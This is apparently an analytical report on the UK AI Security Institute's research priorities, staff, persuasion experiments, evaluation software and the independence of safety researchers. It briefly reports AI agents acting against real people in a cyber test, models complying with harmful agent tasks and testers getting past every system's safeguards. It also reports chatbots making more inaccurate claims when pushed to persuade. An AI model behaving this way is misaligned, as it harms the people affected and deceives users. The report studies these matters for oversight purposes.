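| Alignment | Mainly through safety cases, from 2024 | A separate programme, with mathematical theory |
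| Bias | In Sunak's promise of 2023 | Absent |

Bias is the only subject that clearly disappeared, and it had fit poorly with the AI Security Institute's choice of models since well before the renaming. In its first year, the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. That helps find dangers that appear only in the most capable models, but bias is a problem in older and cheaper models too. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives similar reasons for choosing a subject. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is best placed to reduce. By that last standard, bias would rank below cyberattacks even if the institute thought them equally harmful.

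The agenda also added societal resilience, which the institute called a new activity for 2025. It includes overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market and the instability that many interacting AI agents might cause in financial markets. In its work on human influence, the institute planned to study the emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. These subjects are closer to Sunak's social harms than to espionage. But being on the agenda doesn't guarantee a subject any staff. When the AI Security Institute advertised for a research director in August 2025, its summary of risks covered weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control, and none of the three teams it offered the new director worked on AI's effects on society.

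The British institute was working on long-range theory in 2025, so the claim that government pushed such work out is wrong there. Its alignment programme aims to keep AI systems honest as they become superintelligent. The team starts with a sketch of a safety case. It writes down the claim that a model is honest, works out which arguments and evidence would have to hold for the claim to be true, and looks for the gaps. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a companion post to the agenda, explains that many of these gaps should become well-defined problems in existing fields. A specialist in one of those fields could then work on a gap without taking on the whole problem of alignment.

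For some steps of the safety case, the team wants what it calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that if a process such as training has converged, meaning roughly that further training would change little, then the system has a certain property, such as honesty. The proof doesn't show that training will converge, so the team also needs experimental and theoretical reasons to expect it. This work is slow, and it would be of little use to an official who wants to know whether a model released next month can hack a bank. Several members of the team left in 2026 for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's non-profit, so the institute's interest in theory may have depended on people it no longer employs.

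Research also shifted from measuring dangers to reducing them. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the AI Security Institute warned that capabilities were growing faster than ways to make them safe. It therefore planned to fund research on safety measures and have its own researchers work on them, as well as assess risks.

### Three researchers before and after

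Irving's best-known safety paper dates from 2018, when he worked at OpenAI. With Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, he proposed a method called debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides between them. The hope is that people can judge an argument about a question they couldn't have answered alone. Christiano later joined the American centre and Amodei co-founded Anthropic, so the three went on to work for two governments and a company.

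At the UK institute, Irving worked first on safety cases and later on alignment, where he returned to debate. In its 2025 agenda, the institute promised a safety case for honesty based on the 2018 paper. It also listed a known weakness of debate among the problems to solve: a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. Irving therefore brought his existing subject into government at least as much as he took up a new one there.

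His technical advice also went from about 80% narrow to 80% broad, ranging from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. In *Reflections on AISI*, he explains that the kind of work the institute does depends on how well established a risk is. Where developers agree about a danger and have built defences, as they have against biological misuse, the institute can try to break them. People still disagree about how plausible loss of control is, so researchers have less to test. This may be a better explanation than any instruction from a minister for why security dominates the institute's published evaluations.

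Christopher Summerfield, the cognitive neuroscientist, seems to have changed subject far more, but he had turned to language models and politics before he joined the institute. In 2022 he co-wrote a DeepMind study that trained a model to write statements on which people with differing views could agree. The government job shifted his focus to persuasion, and he has helped to lead experiments on whether, and how far, AI can change political opinions.

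Yarin Gal became known for a 2016 method, devised with Zoubin Ghahramani, for estimating how uncertain a neural network is about its answers. He continued this work in government, and in 2024 he and colleagues at Oxford published a way to use a language model's uncertainty to detect when it is making things up. He also worked on misuse. With others, he and Xander Davies wrote AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. According to the AI Security Institute, leading models were surprisingly compliant even without a jailbreak, and jailbroken models could still carry out harmful tasks with several steps. The lead author, Maksym Andriushchenko, later won one of the institute's alignment grants in Tübingen.

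A few well-known papers can't replace the three researchers' full publication records, but they do suggest which fields their time came from. Summerfield's came partly from neuroscience, and Gal's from machine learning research at Oxford. None of the three had been known for work on bias. Government hiring may have enlarged the field by bringing in people from neighbouring subjects, rather than drawing them away from other safety topics.

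### The persuasion experiments

Summerfield's largest study for the institute is also the best example of work that government made easier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a chatbot politically persuasive. Five of its ten authors worked at the institute, two of them while also at Oxford. *Science* later published the study, according to the AI Security Institute's website, but the figures here are from the July 2025 preprint.

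Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults held written conversations with one of 19 language models. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Before and after talking to the model, they rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. The researchers covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and told the model which position to argue for. They also gave it one of eight instructions at random, for example to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts and evidence. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing people's final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

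The study had three experiments. The first, with 29,560 people, compared models of very different sizes. For the second, with 27,605 people, the researchers trained models to be more persuasive. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. The third experiment, with 19,812 people, repeated this with newer commercial models.

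| Change | Gain in persuasion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to persuade | 2.3 |
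| Arguments tailored to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter did little to make AI more persuasive, though many people had feared it would. Model size mattered less than how the developer had trained the model after the initial stage. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Small models can benefit too. With the reward model, a version of Llama with eight billion parameters moved opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, which matched the older GPT-4o.

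Models were most persuasive when they made many claims that could be fact-checked. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The researchers compared a sample of another AI model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, then used that model to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate. But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate only 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more convincing.

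The researchers estimated that a model with everything set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In the first experiment, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change a month after talking to GPT-4o.

The random assignment and huge sample make this strong evidence about what a conversation can do, but weaker evidence about elections, since the participants were paid and few voters may choose to discuss tax policy with a chatbot for nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They also suggested that AI could out-persuade even elite humans because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this and found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary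 people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and competitive debaters, including four world champions.

The institute began its persuasion experiments ten weeks before it was renamed and finished them twelve weeks after. Its research on political opinion and false claims evidently continued under the new name, even though ministers had dropped freedom of speech and no longer mentioned misinformation. Companies and universities devoted little of their research to the subject. In the papers collected by Strauss and colleagues, persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and a few other high-stakes areas together made up only 4% of company research and 6% of university research.

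### Inspect

The institute may have influenced how people test models more than which risks they study. Its main contribution is Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Each test has three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that puts them to the model, and a scorer that marks the results. The solver can give the model tools, such as a command line in a sealed-off computer, and the scorer can check for an exact answer or use another model to judge it. Inspect can run the same test on models from different companies and logs each step, so another laboratory can repeat the test or read what the model did. Without shared software, two groups can get different scores for the same model because one gave it better tools.

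Independent evaluators and other national institutes use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They think it could become the standard tool for companies, non-profits and public bodies if the government keeps paying for it. In 2026 the AI Security Institute also released an *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the software it uses for testing, with links to the open-source parts. The institute hopes others will use the guide to build "their own AISI". Members of the international network showed each other such tools in Seoul that July, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

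These accounts come from the institute and two writers who admire it, and they don't include the number of users. Still, Inspect is a more direct effect of government hiring than most, because anyone who runs it is using something the institute's engineers built. It could also influence what researchers study, though nobody has checked whether it has. Once tests are easy to write and run, researchers have more reason to study dangers that a test can measure, such as hacking skill, than harms that build up slowly across a society.

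### What counts of papers show

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output grew by 312%, but safety was still about 2% of all AI research. These figures are estimates, because ETO trained a machine learning model to find the articles and used a very broad definition of AI safety.

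ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, allow a rough comparison between countries. British output grew by 119%, while output in Germany and Italy, which had no national institute of the British kind, grew by 139% and 176%. These figures show no sign that government hiring made British research grow unusually fast. But the period includes only one full year after the institute's founding, and some of the institute's work never becomes an article. ETO's earlier figures also imply about 13,500 articles with American authors, while the newer ones give 11,829, even though the later period drops a year with few articles and adds one with many. ETO probably changed its data or method in between, so small differences between countries mean little.

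ETO's totals don't show which subjects grew. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) provide a good baseline for this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, because they stopped searching for papers on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They collected 2,783 papers from two databases of academic research and from the citations of 11 influential papers, kept 383 after screening, and sorted those by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which cause models to fail on messy or unusual data. None of the eight kinds of risk was the use of a capable model to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon.

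Most peer-reviewed safety research before the institutes existed was about making AI reliable. Only about a tenth of the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments, so the research wasn't mainly long-range theory. They use these results to argue that AI safety is much broader than preventing human extinction. They acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on advanced AI appears first, so their review is a better baseline for academic engineering than for the community from which the institutes recruited.

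In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that community's largest employers, had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into one category. Papers on better ways to train models on human feedback made up 39%, interpretability 24%, robustness 13% and safety evaluations 11%.

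Two categories account for 50 of the 80 papers, which supports Irving's view that company safety teams try too narrow a range of strategies. Delaney and colleagues attribute part of this to companies' incentives. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it. Interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and model organisms had few or no papers and little prospect of more. Delaney and colleagues thought these subjects might progress slowly unless governments, universities or philanthropists took them up. Britain has since paid for work on model organisms through its grant to the Tübingen team. The institute has also worked on controlling models that might be untrustworthy, another subject on which the three companies had published no papers. These counts leave out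 research the companies did not publish.

The findings of Strauss and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the claim that government redirected the field. They used an AI model to sort their safety and reliability papers into eight subjects, and gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. The five companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and did less work on bias until only the universities were still studying it. The data end in March 2025, one month after the renaming, so companies had turned towards evaluations and away from bias well before Kyle dropped the subject. But this makes his decision look worse, because it removed a public body from a subject that companies had already abandoned.

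The most recent figures come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. AI safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and grew especially fast between 2023 and 2024. That timing fits the claim that governments turned the field towards security, but the subjects of the papers don't. Of 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability and 457 about training models to be aligned. Only 55 were about tests for dangerous capabilities, and three about biological risk. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the categories are rough, and biosecurity specialists often publish elsewhere or not at all. Even so, a turn towards security would probably have produced more than a few dozen papers on these last two subjects.

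Safety cases are a better example of a subject that grew after government hired people to work on it. Delaney and colleagues didn't include them among their 11 approaches in 2024, although their list covered technical methods more than ways of arguing that a system is safe. By January 2026 there was enough work for a systematic review, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which considered only publications that explicitly link AI to safety cases. Irving's team was only partly responsible for this growth, since engineers in aviation and nuclear power had used safety cases for decades and AI companies became interested in them at around the same time.

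### Other causes

The effect of more capable models is the hardest to separate from that of government hiring. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network is of little use if the model can't write a working program. In his letter, Kyle justified the new focus by citing a clear rise, over the previous 18 months, in the capabilities most relevant to national security. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives a similar reason for its latest priorities, that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Better models had also led Britain to set up the institute. They therefore produced both the jobs and much of the demand for security research, and the two would have grown together even if the jobs had no effect on which topics the field studied.

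Companies' priorities are a strong alternative explanation for the growth of evaluations and the neglect of bias, because companies employ many more researchers than the institutes do. But the institutes also influence companies, since a developer that expects an outside body to test its next model has a good reason to run similar tests first. Some of the shift that Strauss and colleagues found in company research could therefore be an indirect effect of government, though it can't be an effect of the renaming.

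Philanthropists were funding safety research long before governments were. At the three conferences, 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, at least ten times as many as acknowledged any other philanthropic funder. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the questions that Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, wants to fund this year, though the foundation also welcomes other proposals that serve the same aims. Such lists can attract applicants just as an institute's agenda can. But philanthropists don't all steer research in the same direction. Schmidt Sciences also supported Kasirzadeh's work on the review that argued for a broader view of the field.

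Neither philanthropy nor the institutes can directly account for most of the recent growth. Of 954 safety papers at the 2026 conferences with full text available, only 150 had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most of the others probably came from ordinary machine learning researchers who had become interested in the problems of language models.

Real incidents can change an agenda within weeks. After reporting in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people in a cyber test, Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and put several teams to work on its own security, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had tightened the agents' internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of its evaluations.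 The cause of this change is unusually clear, but the incident came too late to explain the agenda of 2025. It also doesn't seem to have pushed out other subjects. On 26 October the institute published two studies of biological AI. In one, its researchers found that filtering a protein model's training data was an effective safeguard, though later training might undo it.

Researchers' moves had the clearest effect on work that nobody else was likely to do. AI companies had little reason to pay for tens of thousands of conversations that might show how their products could mislead voters, and few university laboratories could have afforded them. Hiring Summerfield and his colleagues probably made the persuasion study possible, at least on that scale. Similarly, the alignment programme's particular mix of safety cases and theory owes a lot to Irving. The moves made less difference to cyber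 evaluations, because companies and non-profits also run them and would have needed more of them as models improved, whoever employed the testers.

Separating these causes across the whole field would require a comparison group. The institute could provide one by tracking the later papers of people it hired and finalists it narrowly rejected, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with accepted and rejected conference authors. If the people it hired moved towards security much faster than the rejected finalists, better models couldn't be the whole explanation, because both groups had seen the same models.

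## Are researchers more independent in government than in a company or a university?

An employer can influence what a researcher studies, whether they publish an unwelcome result, and whether they keep their job afterwards. Academics are generally the freest to publish, but they have the least access to unreleased models, so no employer offers the most independence in every respect.

| | AI company | UK AISI | University |
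|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a publication? | Managers | Officials, and a developer if it set conditions on access | Usually nobody, unless a sponsor's contract allows it |
| Who can end the job? | The company, often at short notice | The department, which can also let a two-year contract lapse | The university, which needs strong grounds to dismiss a tenured professor |
| Who controls access to unreleased models? | The company | Developers, by agreement | Developers, who rarely grant it |
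| Who pays? | Customers and investors | Taxpayers | The university, plus outside funders for research |

### Publishing and dismissal

Company researchers have the fewest written protections. Their employer normally owns their work and decides which results to publish. Some companies have also tried to limit what people say after leaving. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. Since January 2026 a California law has forbidden frontier developers to punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it does not protect staff who publish research the company wants to keep private.

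Civil servants need permission to publish official information, and their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. The Civil Service Code gives some protection to honest advice. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* restate its four values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. An official under pressure to change a test result could complain under the Code, and the Civil Service Commission helps to handle such complaints, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. But a minister could still decide not to publish an accurate report, and American officials reportedly paused the US centre's reports on models in 2026.

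Professors don't normally need their university's approval to publish a paper. In Britain, the Education Reform Act 1988 protects academics' freedom to "question and test received wisdom" without risking their jobs. The same act ended tenure for anyone appointed or promoted after November 1987, so British professors can lose their posts in a reorganisation. In the United States, many universities follow a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors, which supports full freedom to research and publish and allows universities to dismiss tenured professors only for adequate cause or in a financial emergency. Postdocs have much the same freedom to publish but far less job security. Academic freedom didn't protect researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute from losing their jobs when Oxford stopped renewing contracts there.

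Most American companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and Collin Burns's removal within days suggests that a senior government post can be just as insecure. UK AISI's two-year contracts are more secure, but a manager who disliked a researcher's findings could let the contract run out instead of dismissing the researcher.

### Access and money

UK AISI's testers depend on developers to keep lending them models, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The dispute of September 2026 showed that a foreign government can interfere too. There is no public evidence that UK AISI has softened a result to keep its access, and it has published some embarrassing results, including the finding that its testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. A professor who works on open-weight models doesn't need anyone's permission and doesn't risk losing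 access.

Company staff often receive part of their pay in shares, so a safety finding that delays a release could cost them money. Government testers have no such stake unless they kept shares from an earlier job, but AI companies may still influence their employer's budget. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give more money and support to the US centre, which tests OpenAI's models. This puts the centre's staff under no obligation to OpenAI, but their position would be awkward if their budget came to depend on the company's lobbying.

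Companies can also partly fund professors' grants, as OpenAI did by contributing to the Alignment Project. UK AISI chose the projects, which makes it harder for OpenAI to reward friendly researchers, though applicants still know where some of the money comes from.

### When a tester joins a developer

The British rules on jobs after government are meant to prevent three problems. An official might favour a company in the hope of a job there, exploit government contacts or sensitive information after leaving, or give a new employer an unfair advantage over its competitors. All three could arise at UK AISI. Its testers may see several companies' unreleased models, and they know the secret parts of its methods.

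The rules cover people on fixed-term contracts, so they would apply to a researcher on a 24-month contract who had tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then received a job offer from OpenAI. They apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave, and to staff below that level for one year, or exceptionally two. Seniority depends on grade "and equivalents", but the rules don't specify whether an engineer whose allowance brings their pay up to a director's counts as senior.

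The researcher would have to apply for approval before accepting the offer. Officials below director general need approval only if their case meets at least one of seven conditions. This case meets two, because the researcher had official dealings with OpenAI in their last two years in the job and saw commercially sensitive information about one of its competitors. They would also have to fill in the longer of two application forms. The Cabinet Office's guidance reserves the shorter one for lower-risk roles, including academic teaching and research, so a move to Oxford would involve less paperwork than one to OpenAI.

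The researcher's department, probably now the Cabinet Office, would decide. The Cabinet Office is also responsible for the rules. The department could approve the move outright or impose conditions for up to two years after the researcher's last day. For example, it might make the researcher wait before starting work, or forbid them to lobby the government or take part in OpenAI's dealings with the institute. It could also advise against the job, because the guidance says conditions can't always remove the risk when someone has seen commercially sensitive information.

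The most likely outcome is approval with a waiting period and limits on the work. Under the guidance, former officials are expected not to work in a sector they had regulatory or commercial responsibility for, but UK AISI doesn't regulate anybody. A waiting period would be fairly effective, because knowledge of an unreleased model loses much of its value once the model is released. It would be less effective at protecting secret test methods that the institute still uses.

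If the researcher had previously worked at an AI company, the department would treat the return to a former career as a mitigating factor, because someone who already had experience of the industry gains less from their time in government. But this could make it easier for a former DeepMind engineer to join OpenAI than for a neuroscientist with no history in the industry, even if both had seen the same confidential information.

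During the waiting period, the department should first look for other government work for the researcher, and if there is none, it can consider paying them. It must tell OpenAI about any conditions. It has to publish a summary of the case only if the researcher was a senior civil servant, so the public might never learn that a more junior tester had joined a company whose models they had tested.

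If the researcher broke the conditions, the government could do little. Lord Pickles, a former chair of the committee that advised on these cases, called it "toothless", according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. The government closed the committee in October 2025 and gave its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission, but did not change the rules. In 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, heard that the rules would be unenforceable unless the government was prepared to use criminal sanctions. Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, reports that the watchdog recommended exploring penalties, including for the new employer, and publishing a register of serious breaches. It also warned that a more punitive system could deter talented people from joining the civil service.

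Britain can object to a wider range of moves than the United States can, but American law is easier to enforce. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, makes some contacts with government a crime for former officials. It permanently bars them from representing an employer to the federal government on a specific matter, such as a contract with a particular company, if they worked on it personally and substantially. Some senior officials also can't lobby their former agency for a year. But the law doesn't stop anyone from taking a job, so Elizabeth Kelly was free to join Anthropic after leaving the American institute. Former officials can also generally advise colleagues behind the scenes.

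In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) abolished the requirement that former staff get clearance before working on certain matters. The agency argued that the rule duplicated other laws and had made it harder to hire economists and technologists, who faced no similar restriction elsewhere in government.

British ministers have made the same complaint. Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, said the old system was "too slow and puts people off government roles". Isabel Doverty, the last chair of the abolished committee, wanted the rules to take account of the civil service's need for short-term specialists, according to Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba*. Many of UK AISI's recruits fit that description, and a year of restrictions is long relative to a two-year job.

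The Civil Service Commission began reviewing the rules in spring 2026, after running the new system for the most senior officials for six months, according to its *Advising on exits* (2026). It published the review on 17 November, with recommendations for modernising how senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers leave government. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* supports reform as part of opening up the civil service. The recommendations have no force until the government changes the rules.

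The review concentrates on senior people, but departments decide most cases, including those of nearly all the institute's researchers. The Civil Service Commission has only recently begun to check how well departments do this, and published its first audit of these decisions in September 2026. The audit is part of a programme that covers 20 ministerial departments, according to the Commission's *The Audit Process*. Such an audit could show whether departments treat similar cases alike, which matters more to a departing engineer than the rules for permanent secretaries.

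Rules on exits also deal poorly with the first problem, that a tester may go easy on a future employer while still in government, because the test is over by the time anyone applies for permission. The temptation may be weaker than it looks, since companies hire red-teamers for their skill at finding flaws, but a tester might still be reluctant to criticise a company in public. Requiring staff to withdraw from testing a company as soon as they discuss a job with it would help more than a long wait before they can join.

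### Shared funders and beliefs

A more general criticism is that researchers can change employers but stay in the same small community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make this argument most fully in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They describe four ways this community spreads its ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so advice from seemingly independent sources may reflect the same assumptions.

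Many careers in this field fit that description. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote the 2018 paper on debate together. Irving later joined the UK institute, Christiano joined the US institute, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic, whose models both institutes tested. Some early government recruits had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both.

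Philanthropists have also paid for government advisers more directly. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the advisers would shift lawmakers' attention from existing harms to speculative ones. Horizon denied promoting a particular agenda. UK AISI pays its staff from public money, so this criticism applies more to the places where they trained than to their salaries.

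The effect on policy is harder to establish. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on Ahmed and colleagues to argue that the culture they describe drives much of today's research and policymaking. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and deliberately left parallel ones largely unexplored. Most scientific fields have conferences, prizes and favourite funders, so showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing it with other fields. A shared background also doesn't make researchers' test results wrong.

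In Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed also says that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. Her argument was more persuasive when the case for urgency rested mainly on forecasts. The 2026 incident in the British institute's own cyber tests is reason for alarm whether or not someone is an effective altruist.

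Lazar and Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in July 2023, while Britain was setting up its taskforce. They objected more to the field's methods than to its social connections. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems, and governments were about to choose their own research priorities. Lazar and Nelson thought a technical agenda couldn't answer the most important questions. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. On this view, recruiting engineers with no ties to existing safety groups wouldn't be enough, because they might ask the same narrow questions.

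Others think a wider definition would make the field less useful. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a venture capital executive, who called it absurd to confuse threats to human civilisation with the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad view. They count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and think people should judge each project on its merits. The dispute matters for hiring because an institute's definition of safety determines who looks qualified to work there.

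Defenders of the institutes can reply that expertise was scarce. When Ian Hogarth arrived in 2023, his ministry had one frontier AI researcher. If the government had refused to hire anyone with links to AI companies or safety non-profits, it would have had to learn from the companies how to test their models, which would hardly have made it more independent. This reply is weaker now because most recent conference papers on safety have no known link to the field's dedicated organisations or funders, so governments can recruit from a much larger group.

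They can also point to declarations of interests. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic, and British officials have to declare relevant financial interests. But the public may struggle to find the declarations. Allott reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission wanted the Cabinet Office to make them easier to find and understand. Declarations also cover shares and paid work better than the friendships and beliefs that Ahmed and colleagues mostly write about.

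The best reply is that UK AISI has brought in people from outside the network. Christopher Summerfield came from neuroscience, the institute's directors came from the civil service or politics, and its advisory board includes people from national security. It has also given grants to economists, physicists and statisticians. This counts against the claim that one community controls the institute, but it only partly answers Lazar and Nelson. Summerfield's experiments on persuasion are an exception, but most of the outsiders brought new methods to questions the institute had already chosen.

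Outsiders may also be useful as critics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. One of those strengths is regular criticism from people who don't share an author's assumptions. UK AISI invites some of this criticism when it publishes in journals such as *Science*, but it can't for results it keeps secret.

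### Pressure from ministers and security officials

Other critics worry that the institutes have too little independence from the state. Hersey saw the appointment of Adam Beaumont from GCHQ as part of a pattern of similar changes at institutes around the world. In the United States the concern is more immediate, since officials have asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials told the Associated Press about this anonymously, to avoid repercussions for people still working there. Their caution is weak evidence of retaliation, but it suggests that the centre's staff don't feel free to discuss their independence.

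If a small network has too much influence, ministers and career officials should supervise the researchers more closely, but if politicians have too much influence, the researchers need more protection from them. Both criticisms could be partly right. The network probably had more influence in 2023, when the institutes were choosing their first staff and projects, and ministers have had more since they began renaming the institutes and rewriting their duties.

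UK AISI responds to the second charge by arguing that research affects decisions only if it reaches the people who make them. Irving, for example, could check the Seoul commitments before the companies signed them, whereas a professor might have seen the text only afterwards.

This is a good argument for working near ministers, but not for giving them control over results. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety in the United States, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. Although these researchers work for the government, buyers can look up how a car performed. However, their agency is a regulator with a settled purpose, whereas the AI institutes test models that companies lend them and have duties that ministers can rewrite. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British institute as being in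 a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. New legal powers would make it less dependent on companies, but could also give ministers more reason to interfere in its findings.

### Which post suits which work

Tenured professors are best placed to criticise a company or a government in public, or to work for ten years on a theory that may fail. Such work rarely requires access to an unreleased model. Tenure protects the professors who do it, but protects their students and postdocs much less. Professors who also work for a company give up some of this freedom, at least on subjects the company considers confidential.

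Government is a good place for research that compares several companies' unreleased models or uses classified information. The British institute is currently better for this work than the American centre, whose staff have less freedom to publish results and more reason to fear sudden changes in leadership. But the British advantage depends mostly on the current government's habits and developers' goodwill, and the Civil Service Code wouldn't stop a future minister from keeping reports secret.

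Company jobs are best for changing how a model is trained or studying its internals before release. They offer the least protection to a researcher who wants to tell the public that the employer's model is unsafe. Someone who expects to do that should probably find out before joining what they will have to sign when they leave.

These judgements rest mainly on written rules and a few well-known disputes, and rules are an imperfect guide to what people dare to write. No one has published counts of the papers that managers, officials or sponsors have stopped, and a researcher who drops an awkward project before anyone objects leaves no record. An anonymous survey that asked staff at all three kinds of employer the same questions would help. The British government could also publish how many people leave its institute for companies whose models it tests, without naming them.
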